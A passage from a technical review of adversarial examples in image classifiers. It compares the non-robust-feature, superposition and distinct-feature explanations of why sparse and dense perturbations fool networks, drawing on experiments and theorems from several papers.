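To test whether networks really use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as a person can see, every label is wrong. They did this in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Pick a target class for each training picture, and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network choose that class.
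3. Save the perturbed picture with the target class as its label. A picture may still look like a dog, for example, but have the label "frog".
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that always takes the next class in the list.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures | On clean Restricted ImageNet pictures |
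|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network had learned to recognise frogs from perturbed pictures that looked like other things, so the perturbations must have contained something that real pictures of frogs also contain.

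The fixed rule makes the test harder. It labels every dog picture "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the new network gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the pattern reversed, with 65.5% shifted labels and 5.8% correct ones. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's output, so perturbations made with it add little that predicts the target class.

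The random version has a weakness, because a perturbation might also add faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule largely removes this weakness. During training, the clear shape of a dog predicts the label "frog" much more strongly than any faint traces of a frog do, and relying on that shape gives wrong answers afterwards.

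In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they started with an unrelated picture and altered it until both pictures produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained normally on the altered pictures classified 85.4% of test pictures correctly without an attack, and 21.9% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The corresponding accuracies were 95.3% and 0% for normal training on the original pictures, and 90.8% and 70.9% for adversarial training. Changing the data alone therefore produced part of the robustness of adversarial training.

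All these experiments used ℓ2 budgets, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. A budget of 0.5 is too small to turn even one pixel from black to white, which requires an ℓ2 distance of 1.73. A budget of 3 is enough to do this to three pixels, but PGD under an ℓ2 budget steps along the whole gradient, so it normally changes nearly every value. The results are strong evidence that dense perturbations can carry real information about the target class, but they don't show whether sparse ones can.

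Ilyas and colleagues discuss sparse attacks only briefly. They mention a proof by Shamir and colleagues that the shape of a classifier's decision boundaries can lead to sparse adversarial perturbations, but object that it doesn't account for the distance to the boundary or the valid range of the inputs, so it can't be used to tell a brittle classifier from a moderately robust one.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

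Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all dense attacks work this way. An ordinary attack on a network f makes f choose a target class t. Nakkiran's attack also keeps ten other networks on the correct class y, by minimising

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where x′ is the perturbed picture and L is the error of a network relative to a given class. If a perturbation contained a genuine feature of class t, the ten other networks would probably respond to it too. The second term penalises this, so the attack has to rely on quirks of f.

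The table gives results for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. The last two columns show results from repeating the mislabelled-data test with the next class as the target.

| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a newly trained network | Correct answers after training on the perturbed pictures | Shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
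| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the attacked network but rarely fooled another, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the classes. A network can therefore have weaknesses that don't correspond to any pattern in the data.

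Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing a network's other faults won't make it robust. They also see support for their view that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features. They had trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures, and the types that learned the most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks don't learn useful features from them.

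The results also depended on the budget. With ordinary PGD under the ℓ∞ budget, the new network gave more shifted answers than correct ones, while under the ℓ2 budget correct answers were slightly more common. In the original ℓ2 test, they were far more common. Nakkiran's ℓ2 budget was five times as large and the networks were different, so the type of budget may not be the only reason. Even so, we clearly can't assume that a result for one budget holds for the others.

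Nakkiran also argues that the formal definition is empty, because every dataset has non-robust features by that standard. Anyone can take a robust feature and redefine it to give the opposite answer on pictures that never occur in the data but lie within an attacker's reach. The new feature is just as useful as the old one on real pictures, but it isn't robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea. Their main defence is their experiment, because they say artificially constructed features like these would not have taught a new network to classify clean pictures.

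Fragility can arise even when the only useful pattern is very robust. Nakkiran made pictures that were entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value fooled this network on almost every test picture. It had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility probably came from memorising the wrong labels.

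A sparse version of the mislabelled-data test would change a few pixels of each training picture until the network chose the next class, and then continue as before. Accuracy well above 10% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures would show that sparse perturbations carry genuine features too. A result near 10% would be harder to interpret, because a few pixels with extreme colours stand out. The new network might learn only which of these pixels go with which label and miss a weaker pattern that also occurs in clean pictures.

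### Interference between stored features

To show how superposition causes interference, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the activity of a layer as a sum h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. If the directions have length 1, later layers can read feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

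$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero. But a layer with m dimensions can have at most m such directions, so if it stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

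Suppose feature j is absent from a picture, and 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of those 50 by 0.2, the reading for feature j rises by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as though the feature were fully present. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, and a network can learn to subtract a constant that cancels most of it. An attacker can produce combinations of features that never occur naturally and cause more interference than the constant can cancel. Small effects add up here as they do in the linear view, but across features instead of pixels.

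### Toy networks with 100 features and 20 units

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

(The paper writes the second equation this way, but it should use Wᵀh, because the reconstruction has to start from h.) ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The experimenters measured superposition as the number of stored features per hidden unit, estimated by summing the squared entries of W and dividing by the number of units. A value above 1 means that features share dimensions, and storing all 100 features at full strength would give 5.

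Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every feature appears in every input, the network stores only as many features as it has room for. When each feature is rarely present, overlapping features seldom interfere with each other, and the network stores more. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present between 100% and 10% of the time, and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. The networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, except for a dip in vulnerability when they stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

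In the reverse experiment, adversarial training made the networks more robust. At a given level of sparsity in the data, the robust networks stored fewer features per unit. In one pair of networks compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks also tended to resist attack better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

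This is good evidence that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy networks. However, changing how often features appear also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with more superposition look more robust, not less. They also point out that the adversarially trained networks showed the same trend with the data unchanged. That check is weaker, because training for robustness is what reduced superposition in those networks.

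For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence, and it covered only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. They used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count all the features in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features chosen from a long list. More superposition should make reconstruction harder. With the same number of active features, the activity of more robust networks was easier to reconstruct, which suggests that they had less superposition.

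Gorton and Lewis say they have no other explanation for this result. Another possible explanation is that the activity of robust networks varies in fewer ways, which would also make it easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also could not test whether reducing superposition makes a ResNet18 more robust, because no known method controls superposition in a real network.

Attacked pictures also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the deepest part of the ResNet18, clean pictures activated an average of 126 features, compared with 128 for pictures attacked with FGSM and 351 for those attacked with PGD. Gorton and Lewis don't give the norm of these attacks. The PGD figure fits the idea that attackers exploit interference among many features, but pictures that differ from the autoencoder's training data for some other reason might also activate more features.

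*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, using three image datasets and networks ranging from a single layer to a ResNet-18. As network capacity grew, the effect of adversarial training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it. Some networks may therefore become robust without storing fewer features, perhaps by arranging their features differently or learning different ones.

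### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues derive the attack itself from the overlaps. Each input in their toy task is evidence for one of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the inputs into m units with a matrix Wₑ and computes the score of each class c from these units with weights w_c. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation for raising a target class t above the original class s is

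$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

The best attack changes input i in proportion to vᵢᵀ(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction of input i in the compressed layer, and w_t and w_s are the weights for the target and source classes. In the trained networks, inputs for the same class had nearly the same direction, which was close to the weights for that class. The best attack therefore also changes inputs for unrelated classes whenever their directions overlap more with the source's direction than the target's, or the reverse.

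The experimenters compared this prediction with attacks that PGD found under an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two units, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. Random directions had a similarity of 0.

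When the network had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the original class still had the most evidence afterwards, so turning one class into another did not count. In networks with two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

The arrangement of the features also determined how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. A pattern of correlations that covered all the classes led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

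This could also explain Nakkiran's attacks. A perturbation that depends on overlaps specific to one network would fool that network but not others, and would contain no pattern for a new network to learn.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final layer, which computes the class scores. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the source and the target. For example, perturbing a picture of a truck so that the model classifies it as a car might also raise the model's score for "ship" and lower its score for "horse".

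For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average correlation between predicted and measured effects fell from 0.89 with two units to 0.16 with ten. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. These tests used a budget of 2/255, which the paper identifies as an ℓ∞ budget in a related test. The two-unit layer reduced the transformer's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 58.7%, but a ResNet-50 with the same restriction still reached 94.5% and gave a correlation of 0.80.

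The narrow layer partly explains the high correlations. Class scores are weighted sums of the units in that layer, so an attack changes all the scores through a single movement within it. With only two units, and classes spaced evenly around a circle, even a random movement that raises the target's score relative to the source's would give a correlation of roughly 0.6.

The effect also appeared without an artificially narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues removed that layer and strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, until six dimensions instead of 29 captured nearly all the variation in the network's activity. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

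However, more overlap in this layer didn't make the transformers easier to fool. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.6% to 11.5% for a transformer with two units, and from 89.1% to 13.8% for one with ten. The attack therefore fooled the ten-unit transformer on a larger share of the images it could normally classify. Stevinson and colleagues use this comparison to show that vulnerability isn't simply a result of reduced capacity. It also shows that overlap in the final layer can shape an attack without being the main reason it succeeds. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible.

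Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They also found that models do not always share the arrangements that help attacks transfer. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged its classes similarly from one run to the next, but a transformer first trained on millions of other images spaced the classes almost evenly, in an order that varied randomly.

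### How far the two accounts differ

The same experiments often support both accounts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network learned something from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features. The result that ordinary training on an altered dataset produced a more robust network is also ambiguous, because removing features from the dataset left the network with fewer to store. Transfer between networks fits both accounts too.

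The two explanations predict different results for a network with enough room to store every feature separately. If the cause is in the data, the network would still be vulnerable, because it would still use patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. If the cause is superposition, the vulnerability should largely disappear. It did disappear in Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, but the class in that task depends only on the evidence in the inputs, so the task is unlikely to contain the kind of non-robust feature that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

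### What interference predicts for a sparse attack

Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues report an ℓ0 or ℓ1 attack, so the prediction for sparse attacks has to be inferred from the formula. Let g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). A perturbation δ raises the target's score relative to the source's by Σgᵢδᵢ. Because this is a weighted sum, the largest-weights rule applies, and a sparse attacker changes the inputs with the largest entries in g, allowing for how far each input can move.

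For example, a network might store seven classes, A to G, in two units as directions spaced evenly around a circle. Each class has one input between 0 and 1. The input for A is 0.5 and the others are 0. The attacker wants the network to choose the neighbouring class B, whose score is 0.188 lower than A's.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in B's score relative to A's, per unit of input | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.85 |

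Raising B's own input closes the gap only at 0.5, when the evidence for A and B is equal. Raising C's input to just over 0.22 makes the network choose B, even though the input contains no evidence for B. The correct answer remains A until C's input passes 0.5. A dense attacker can get the same result by lowering A and raising B, C and D by 0.083 each. Both attacks exploit the same overlaps, so superposition is enough to cause both in this network.

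The example has only two units, so the overlaps have to be large. When the input contains evidence for only one class, an attacker who changes a single unrelated input can succeed only if that input's entry in g is larger than the target's own entry. Otherwise, the attacker has to raise that input above the original class's, which changes the correct answer. In a 512-dimensional layer, as in a ResNet-18, random directions of length 1 would give unrelated inputs entries of about 0.06, compared with about 1 for the target. Interference in wide layers should therefore help an attacker who disturbs many features much more than one who disturbs only a few.

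But a one-pixel change can spread widely through a network, as Vargas and Su's maps showed, so a perturbation that changes few pixels could still change many features. Interference would then help both kinds of attack. Gorton and Lewis's method could test this by counting the features that a successful one-pixel attack activates. In the deepest part of the ResNet18, a rise in this count from 126 towards the 351 seen with PGD would support a shared mechanism. A count close to 126 would be less informative, because FGSM, which changes almost every pixel, raised it only to 128.

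## The view that they exploit different features

If a network relies on both a strong pixel and the faint average of the whole picture, as in the previous section's example, sparse and dense attacks succeed by changing different features. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simple data model with this contrast to prove that, for certain budgets, no classifier can resist both attacks.

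### One strong feature and many weak ones

The model, which comes from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

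Each weak feature independently follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. The constant α sets how informative the weak features are when a classifier combines them.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. One weak feature is nearly useless by itself, because its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But for y = +1, the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 97.7%, the strong feature predicts the label as accurately as all the weak ones together.

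A dense attacker who moves every value by 0.04 against the label shifts the average of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02 and the average of their sum from 200 to −200. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.96. A sparse attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but using the same budget on the weak features would lower their sum by only 2.

The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers under the best attack of each kind. The third classifier adds 3 times the sign of x₀ to 0.02 times the sum of the weak features, and outputs the sign of the total.

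| Classifier uses | No attack | Dense change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Both | 99.3% | 30% | 69% |

Combining the features gives the best accuracy without an attack, but under attack it only divides the loss of accuracy between the two attacks. In every row, the two accuracies under attack add up to no more than 100%.

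### Why no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove that the same limit holds for every classifier. If the dense attacker may change each value by 2η and the sparse attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 2, the average of the two error rates is at least one half, which is the error rate of a classifier that always outputs +1. They call such attacks "mutually exclusive perturbations" because a classifier that resists one is vulnerable to the other.

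The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first comes from class +1, and the dense attacker lowers each of its weak features by 0.04. Its strong feature is still typical of class +1, but its weak features are now typical of class −1. The second comes from class −1, and the sparse attacker reverses its strong feature. It now also has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.

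The two attacked inputs therefore have exactly the same distribution, although their correct labels differ. Whatever a classifier answers for such an input, the answer is right for one source and wrong for the other. The same is true if the classes swap roles. For these two attacks, which change the input by r∞ and r₁, it follows that

$$P\left(f(x + r_\infty) = y\right) + P\left(f(x + r_1) = y\right) = 1$$

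for every classifier f. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the total.

Neither attacker needs to know anything about the classifier. Each uses a single direction for all inputs and chooses only the sign, so both have one degree of freedom. The conflict therefore depends on where the evidence is and how much of it each budget can reverse, not on how many choices the attackers have.

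A more flexible classifier might avoid the conflict that Demontis and colleagues described for linear classifiers, but not the one in Tramèr and Boneh's model, where the input no longer contains the information needed to separate the two cases.

The result extends to any pair of dual norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. Reversing the strong feature always requires a change of size 2, because only one value moves. Reversing the weak features requires a change of 2η in each of d values, which has an ℓq norm of

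$$2\eta\,d^{1/q} = 2\alpha\,d^{1/q - 1/2}$$

| Budget | Change needed to reverse the strong feature | Change needed to reverse all weak features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 400 |
| ℓ4/3 | 2 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.04 |

As the number of weak features grows, they become easier to reverse under ℓp norms with p > 2 and harder under norms with p < 2. Under the ℓ2 norm, reversing them takes a perturbation of size 2α regardless of their number.

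Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to dense changes conflicts almost completely with robustness to small rotations or shifts, because moving the picture can move the strong feature to a different position. With 49 possible positions, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the dense attack and another can do so against the shifts, but any single classifier's error averages at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

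### How the conflict depends on the budgets

The proof requires that each attacker can reverse a feature completely. Tramèr and Boneh show in an appendix that slightly different budgets allow a useful classifier. They lower the dense budget from 2η to 1.5η, which is 0.03 in the example, and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. The classifier in the last row of the first table then has an error of at most 35%, even if the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each input.

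That classifier works because it uses only the sign of x₀. Reversing the sign lowers the total by 6, however far the attacker moves x₀, and the rest of the ℓ1 budget has almost no effect on the weak features. The dense attacker also lowers the total by 6, by moving 10,000 values 0.03 each. The weak features contribute 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. After either attack, the total stays positive if they contributed more than roughly 3, which is true for about two thirds of inputs.

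An attacker who can mix the two attacks still defeats every classifier at these budgets. Two thirds of the dense budget is enough to move the average of each weak feature to zero, and one third of the ℓ1 budget is enough to move the strong feature to zero, so the perturbed input contains no information about the class. Against a linear classifier, however, mixing never beats the better of the two pure attacks.

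A defender might instead try to identify the type of attack and use a classifier built for it. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) use a toy task to show that different types of attack can produce distinguishable distributions, and they build a defence on that principle. This approach would fail under the budgets of Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, because the same input could equally well come from a dense attack on one class or a sparse attack on the other.

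### What happens with more than one strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh point out that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data, so the theorem need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their weaker hypothesis is that today's models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with these simple distributions.

A small change to the model removes the conflict. Suppose each input has three strong features instead of one, each independently matching the label 97.7% of the time, and the classifier takes a majority vote of their signs. A dense change of 0.04 reverses none of the signs, so accuracy stays at 99.8%. If all three features are correct, the sparse attacker must reverse two of the signs, which takes a total change of more than 2. The classifier therefore keeps 93.3% accuracy against the sparse attack, and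 with five strong features it keeps 99.5%.

The conflict returns if the sparse budget grows in step with the number of strong features. At a fixed budget, however, it depends on whether the reliable evidence is in one place or several. An object in a photograph usually covers many pixels, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the evidence in a real picture is probably more redundant than a single strong value. Attacks on one or a few pixels may therefore succeed because networks fail to use this redundancy, rather than because the data rule out a classifier robust to both kinds of attack.

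### Evidence from real networks

In a thesis on image classifiers, Modas concludes that ℓ1 perturbations exploit different image features from ℓ∞ perturbations. This conclusion rests on a single observation that SparseFool could change a small share of an image's pixels and still fool a network trained to resist dense attacks. The reasoning is that if both attacks relied on the same features, training against one should have protected the network from the other.

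Modas's observation fits the view that the attacks exploit different features, but it doesn't rule out a shared feature, because two attacks can move the same feature by different amounts. Suppose a network relies on the average of 20 values. A dense attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can move this average by about 0.031, while a sparse attacker who changes one value from 0 to 1 moves it by 0.05. If training makes the network robust to changes in the average of up to 0.04, the dense attack fails and the sparse one still succeeds, although both change the same feature.

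In the thesis's CIFAR-10 experiments, SparseFool often changed pixels in places that matter for the wrong class. When it made a network classify an animal as a deer, for example, the changes tended to lie around the head and look somewhat like antlers. Modas suggests that sparse perturbations follow directions that make more sense to people, but are more specific to each network than dense ones. Sparse perturbations made for one of three ImageNet networks fooled another on only 8.2% to 28.2% of pictures.

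These two findings are hard to reconcile if transfer between networks is a sign of features in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, because patterns that resemble antlers should be useful to any network that recognises deer. But SparseFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its perturbations barely cross one network's decision boundary and may fall just short of another's. The resemblance to antlers is also a visual impression from selected pictures, with no measurement of how often dense perturbations produce something similar.

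*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports that, at the budgets it uses, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks found adversarial examples that did not overlap, and concludes that the attacks exploit very different regions of the input space. This is not yet evidence of different features, because even when a classifier is a single weighted sum, the best ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations can each easily exceed the other's budget, although both come from the same weights.

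### Different features with the same mechanism

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem applies to every classifier, however it computes its answer, so it is compatible with the linear view. The first section's classifier with one heavy weight illustrates this. Near-linearity can explain how each change affects a network's output, and the distribution of evidence in the data explains why the two attackers change different inputs.

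*Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) supports a shared mechanism. It argues that ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations tend to point in similar directions when the decision boundary curves only a little, and that training on one type of attack aligns them further by reducing the curvature. However, a very sparse perturbation and a dense one can be nearly orthogonal and still cross the same boundary, even if it is perfectly flat. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a change to one value and an equal-sized change to every value have a cosine similarity of at most 0.018.

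*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives exact guarantees for linear classifiers that work on a compressed version of the input, and shows that these guarantees improve when the compression uses fewer input values. The guarantees cover only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Tramèr and Boneh's model gives a reason to expect the reverse for sparse attacks. A classifier that relies on x₀ alone uses as few input values as possible, and an attacker can defeat it by changing that value.

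### Classifiers that discard extreme values

Tramèr and Boneh's sparse attacker has a limited ℓ1 budget, while an ℓ0 attacker may change a few values by any amount. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies the ℓ0 attacker on data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, one for each class.

Without an attack, the best classifier for such data is a weighted sum. Under an ℓ0 attack, every weighted sum fails, because the attacker can move one value far enough to outweigh all the others. (This assumes that values have no limits. In a picture, no value can go below 0 or above 1, so a weighted sum with even weights can survive many changes.) Delgosha and colleagues replace the sum with a truncated one. They multiply each input by its weight, sort the products s₁ to s_d from largest to smallest, discard the k largest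 and the k smallest, and add up the rest:

$$\langle w, x\rangle_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k} s_i$$

Suppose the products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. If an attacker changes the first one to −100, the ordinary sum falls to −99.2. With k = 1, the truncated sum leaves out −100 and 0.3, and the remaining three products add up to 0.5, which still has the correct sign.

An attacker can do harm without leaving outliers in the sum, but the harm is limited. After changes to at most k values, the truncated sum differs from the original full sum by at most 8k times the largest absolute product in the original input. Delgosha and colleagues show that if the evidence is spread evenly over d values, the classifier can neutralise the attack as d grows, provided k stays below about √d. Above about √d, no classifier does better than guessing. Both thresholds leave out logarithmic factors.

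Those factors matter at realistic sizes. For their evenly spread example with 10,000 values, the error bound exceeds one half even when the attacker changes a single value, so it guarantees nothing. The classifier does considerably better than the bound. On the 10,000 weak features in Tramèr and Boneh's model, the truncated sum loses at worst its 2k most favourable values. This lowers accuracy from 97.7% to about 91% at k = 10 and to about 50% at k = 35, well below √d = 100.

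### When a sparse attacker reaches the weak features

Delgosha and colleagues prove that no classifier can succeed above the threshold by constructing an attack that removes all the information about the class from a set of values while changing only a few of them. The attacker changes only values whose sign supports the correct class, replacing each one with a random number with some probability. The attacker chooses this probability so that the final values have the same distribution for both classes.

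When a feature is weak, its two distributions are already nearly the same, so the attacker rarely has to change its value. If the feature has an average of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacker changes it with a probability of about 1.6%. The attacker can therefore erase the evidence from all 10,000 weak features by changing about 160 values on average.

With an ℓ1 budget of 2, a sparse attacker can do little to the weak features. But an attacker who can change around 160 values can destroy the same evidence that a dense attacker reverses by changing every value. Whether two attacks exploit different features therefore depends partly on their budgets, and results from one-pixel attacks may not apply to attacks on hundreds of pixels.

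Delgosha and colleagues also find that a robust classifier should sometimes ignore the most informative input values. In one example with d values, the average of the first is ±d^(−1/3), while the averages of the others are close to ±d^(−1/2). With d = 10,000, the first is about 4.6 times as strong as each of the others. Their guarantee covers nearly d^(1/2) changes if the classifier discards the first value, but only nearly d^(1/3) if it keeps it.

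In this example, the difference seems to come from the proof, which treats every product as if it could be as large as the largest one. One unusually strong value can lower the truncated sum only by about its own contribution, which shrinks as d grows, so keeping it should do little harm. The broader point is sounder when many inputs carry strong evidence, because the attacker can then erase much of the total with relatively few changes. In another of their examples, where the evidence is spread over groups of very different strengths, the best possible accuracy falls gradually, from 84% without an attack to 76% when the number of changes grows as d^(1/4).

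Later work extended the theory of truncation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) gives another proof of near-optimal robustness for bell-shaped data, and *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the result to other kinds of noise, again for up to about √d changes. In *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani bound how much worse truncated classifiers can perform on new data than on the attacked data used to train them. The bound holds for any distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is low.

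Truncation offers no similar protection against dense attacks. It works by removing a few implausibly extreme values, which only a sparse attacker has to produce. When a dense attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04, no value stands out, and the sum still points to the wrong class after the extremes are discarded.

### Proofs of robustness to sparse attacks

Recent work on ℓ0 robustness has concentrated on verification, which means proving that no allowed change can alter a network's answer for a given picture. This is difficult because the set of changes allowed under an ℓ0 budget isn't convex. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* points out that the set is convex under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, so a mixture of two allowed changes is also allowed. Under an ℓ0 budget, averaging two changes that each alter a different pixel gives a change to both pixels,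 which may exceed the budget.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every allowed sparse change. It made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on the hardest benchmarks of CoVerD, then the leading exact verifier for ℓ0 attacks. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into smaller cases and rules them out, to attacks that change a limited number of pixels.

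The convex hull also directly links sparse and dense robustness, because averaging changes to different sets of pixels produces a smaller change spread across the picture. For a 32 by 32 picture in which every value has room to move by 1, the hull of all ten-pixel changes includes a dense change of 10/1,024 to every value, or about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A linear classifier that withstands every ten-pixel change must therefore withstand this dense change too. So must a deep network if the verifier proves its robustness with linear bounds that hold over the whole hull. A proof that covers the sparse changes case by case may not cover the mixtures between them.

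The link is weak at small budgets. A proof would have to hold for arbitrary changes to 33 pixels to cover the common dense budget of 8/255 in this way. A network could be provably safe from any change to a few pixels and still fail against an ordinary dense attack. A classifier that relied only on Tramèr and Boneh's weak features would be an example.

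## Whether the two attacks hit the same images, regions and directions

If sparse and dense attacks have a common cause, their successes should resemble each other in measurable ways. They might fool a network on the same images, depend on the same regions of an image, or change its pixel values in the same directions.

Under the linear view, both attacks have to close the same score gap, so images with a small gap should be easy to attack either way. The order of difficulty should differ between the two attacks only because some images have more uneven gradients than others. The linear view also predicts that a sparse attack should change the values with the largest gradients, and that a dense attack should push those values in the same direction.

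If both attacks change the same fragile features, they should also transfer to other networks in similar ways. If the cause is interference between stored features, the attacks may resemble each other only in the network's later layers. If they exploit different features, the regions a sparse attack changes need not be especially important to a dense attack.

### The same networks and images

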